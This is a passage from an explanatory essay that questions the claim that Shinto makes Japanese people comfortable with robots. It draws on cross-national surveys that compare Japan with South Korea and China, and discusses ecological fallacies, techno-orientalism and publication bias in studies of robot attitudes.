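Matching people by occupation helps a little. In *Background Analysis on the Anxiety toward New Technology*, Toda, Chuma and colleagues (2017) surveyed teachers, IT engineers and corporate managers in both countries to find what made individuals anxious about AI and robots. Comparing Japanese teachers with American teachers rules out the explanation that one country has more teachers. But it can't separate the effect of Shinto from the effect of trains, because the Japanese teachers live with both.

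Comparing averages can also mislead us about what motivates individuals. In 1950 the American sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely than other people to be able to read. The immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, Japan could have both many shrines and many people who would let a robot operate on them, without shrine-goers being any more willing than their neighbours.

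To find out whether a belief such as animism goes with concern for robots, researchers have to measure both in the same people, as Ikari and colleagues did. Doing this in many countries is better still. Rice and Wu, in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, used a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies to study how religiousness, trust in institutions and other traits relate to opinions of AI, both across economies and within them. Opinions varied widely, with the share of people who thought AI was good for society ranging from 43% to 85%.

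### South Korea and China

If Shinto makes people comfortable with machines, the Japanese should be more comfortable with them than people in similar countries that have no Shinto tradition. South Korea is the best comparison. It also has an ageing population and advanced industry, but far more of its people are Christians. Koreans know Shinto mainly as the religion of Japan's colonial government, which built shrines in Korea and forced people to worship at them. Koreans destroyed or closed nearly all of these shrines after 1945.

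Yet Bautista and colleagues found that South Koreans, like the Japanese, were at ease with driverless cars and robotic surgery. In Pew's 2025 poll, South Koreans were even less likely than the Japanese to be mainly concerned about AI. Evidently, a country does not need Shinto to be comfortable with these machines.

China is a harder test for explanations based on religion. The Communist Party is officially atheist and suppressed religion during the Cultural Revolution, and the country's older traditions are mainly Buddhism, Taoism and folk religion. In the 2024 survey, 55% of people in China trusted self-driving cars a lot or a great deal, compared with 14% in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also cites an OECD report in which scepticism about generative AI is significantly higher in Japan than in other Asian countries.

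Some caution is needed with the Chinese figures, because people in China may use rating scales differently, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 14% and 55%.

A defender of the religious explanation could reply that the real cause is wider, such as a view of nature common to East Asia or the absence of Christianity. The Philippines gives the idea about Christianity some support, since it is overwhelmingly Christian and had the highest concern on all three ISSP questions. But most Kenyans are also Christians, and 31% of Kenyans trusted self-driving cars a lot or a great deal, more than twice the Japanese share. Finland, which has a long Lutheran history, was also near the bottom for worry about jobs.

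South Korea and China show that a country can have attitudes similar to Japan's without Shinto, but not that Shinto has no effect in Japan. People in Japan and South Korea could have arrived at similar attitudes for different reasons.

### Two traditions of making Japan unique

Writers on Japan's robots rarely mention South Korea, partly because the Shinto explanation belongs to nihonjinron ("theories of the Japanese"), a genre of books about Japan's supposedly unique character. These books were especially popular in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japanese readers wanted to know why their economy had done so well. In one bestseller, *The Japanese Brain* (1978), the doctor Tadanobu Tsunoda claimed that Japanese speakers process the sounds of insects in the left half of the brain and Westerners in the right.

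Works in this genre typically compare Japan only with "the West", which often means the United States. A Japanese trait that Americans don't share then looks unique to Japan, even when it is common in South Korea or Taiwan. These works also tend to describe Japanese people as if they all thought alike, which is hard to reconcile with an intraclass correlation of 5 to 7%.

Western writers have a matching habit, called techno-orientalism, of picturing East Asia as both futuristic and alien. The British media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced the term in the early 1990s, when many Americans and Europeans feared Japan's industrial success. They argued that Westerners had come to imagine the Japanese as rather like machines, efficient and without feeling. The idea that a mysterious ancient religion lets the Japanese love robots is more flattering, but it makes them seem just as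 foreign. Allen objects to the Shinto theory for a similar reason.

American and Japanese accounts of Japan's fondness for robots reinforce each other. In 1982 an American reporter asked Tezuka why Japan loved robots, and he answered by contrasting the Japanese with "Christian Occidentals". American readers could see Japan as exotic and Japanese readers could see their nation as specially gifted, so neither group had much reason to ask how Koreans felt about robots.

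### How a stereotype chooses the studies

A stereotype can distort research even if every study is honest, because it affects which studies people run and publish. Suppose 40 teams compare attitudes to robots in Japan and the United States, and no difference exists. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two teams will find one by chance, and their results may point in opposite directions. If so, the team whose Japanese participants seem fonder of robots can cite Shinto as the explanation, while the other can report a surprising reversal of the stereotype. Both results are easier to publish than the 38 that found nothing, so readers would see a literature full of conflicting differences. The published tests of how much people like robots look roughly like this.

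Most editors would have questioned the value of a similar study comparing Portugal with Denmark, because there is no established theory about Danish attitudes to robots. As a result, researchers have compared Japan with Western countries far more often than with its neighbours, although comparisons with the neighbours would reveal more about the influence of Shinto.

The stereotype also influences which questions researchers ask. They ask Japanese participants whether a car has a soul, but seldom whether they ride driverless trains. A study that asks only the first question may find a link with animism and make it part of the explanation, but it can't detect a link with driverless trains.

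The ISSP is less exposed to this problem. According to ISSP's *Digital Societies I* (2023), the group that drafted the questions came from Austria, France, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea, with an adviser from Poland. They were writing a survey about digital life in general and had no particular reason to care whether the Japanese love robots. The finding that people in Japan are comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery is therefore more convincing than it would be in a study designed to explain Japan.

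### A stereotype can still be partly true

Showing where the popular claim came from doesn't refute it, though people who dislike the claim sometimes argue as if it did. Tezuka may have noticed something real about Japanese people, and a reporter can reach a correct conclusion for bad reasons.

Research on the accuracy of national stereotypes has had mixed results. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano, Robert McCrae and colleagues found that what people in 49 cultures believed about their typical compatriot was essentially unrelated to the average results of personality tests there. But the tests may have been at fault, since people who take them probably compare themselves with their compatriots. Three years later, Heine and two colleagues looked at behaviour instead, including how accurate a country's public clocks were and how fast its postal workers served customers. This behaviour matched beliefs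 about each nation's conscientiousness better than it matched people's descriptions of themselves.

To compare how people behave around robots, researchers could offer free driverless taxi rides in Tokyo, Seoul and Phoenix to people who have never taken one, and count how many accept. If more people accepted in Tokyo and Seoul than in Phoenix, that would support the stereotype that Japanese people are at ease with robots, but count against the idea that Japan is unique.
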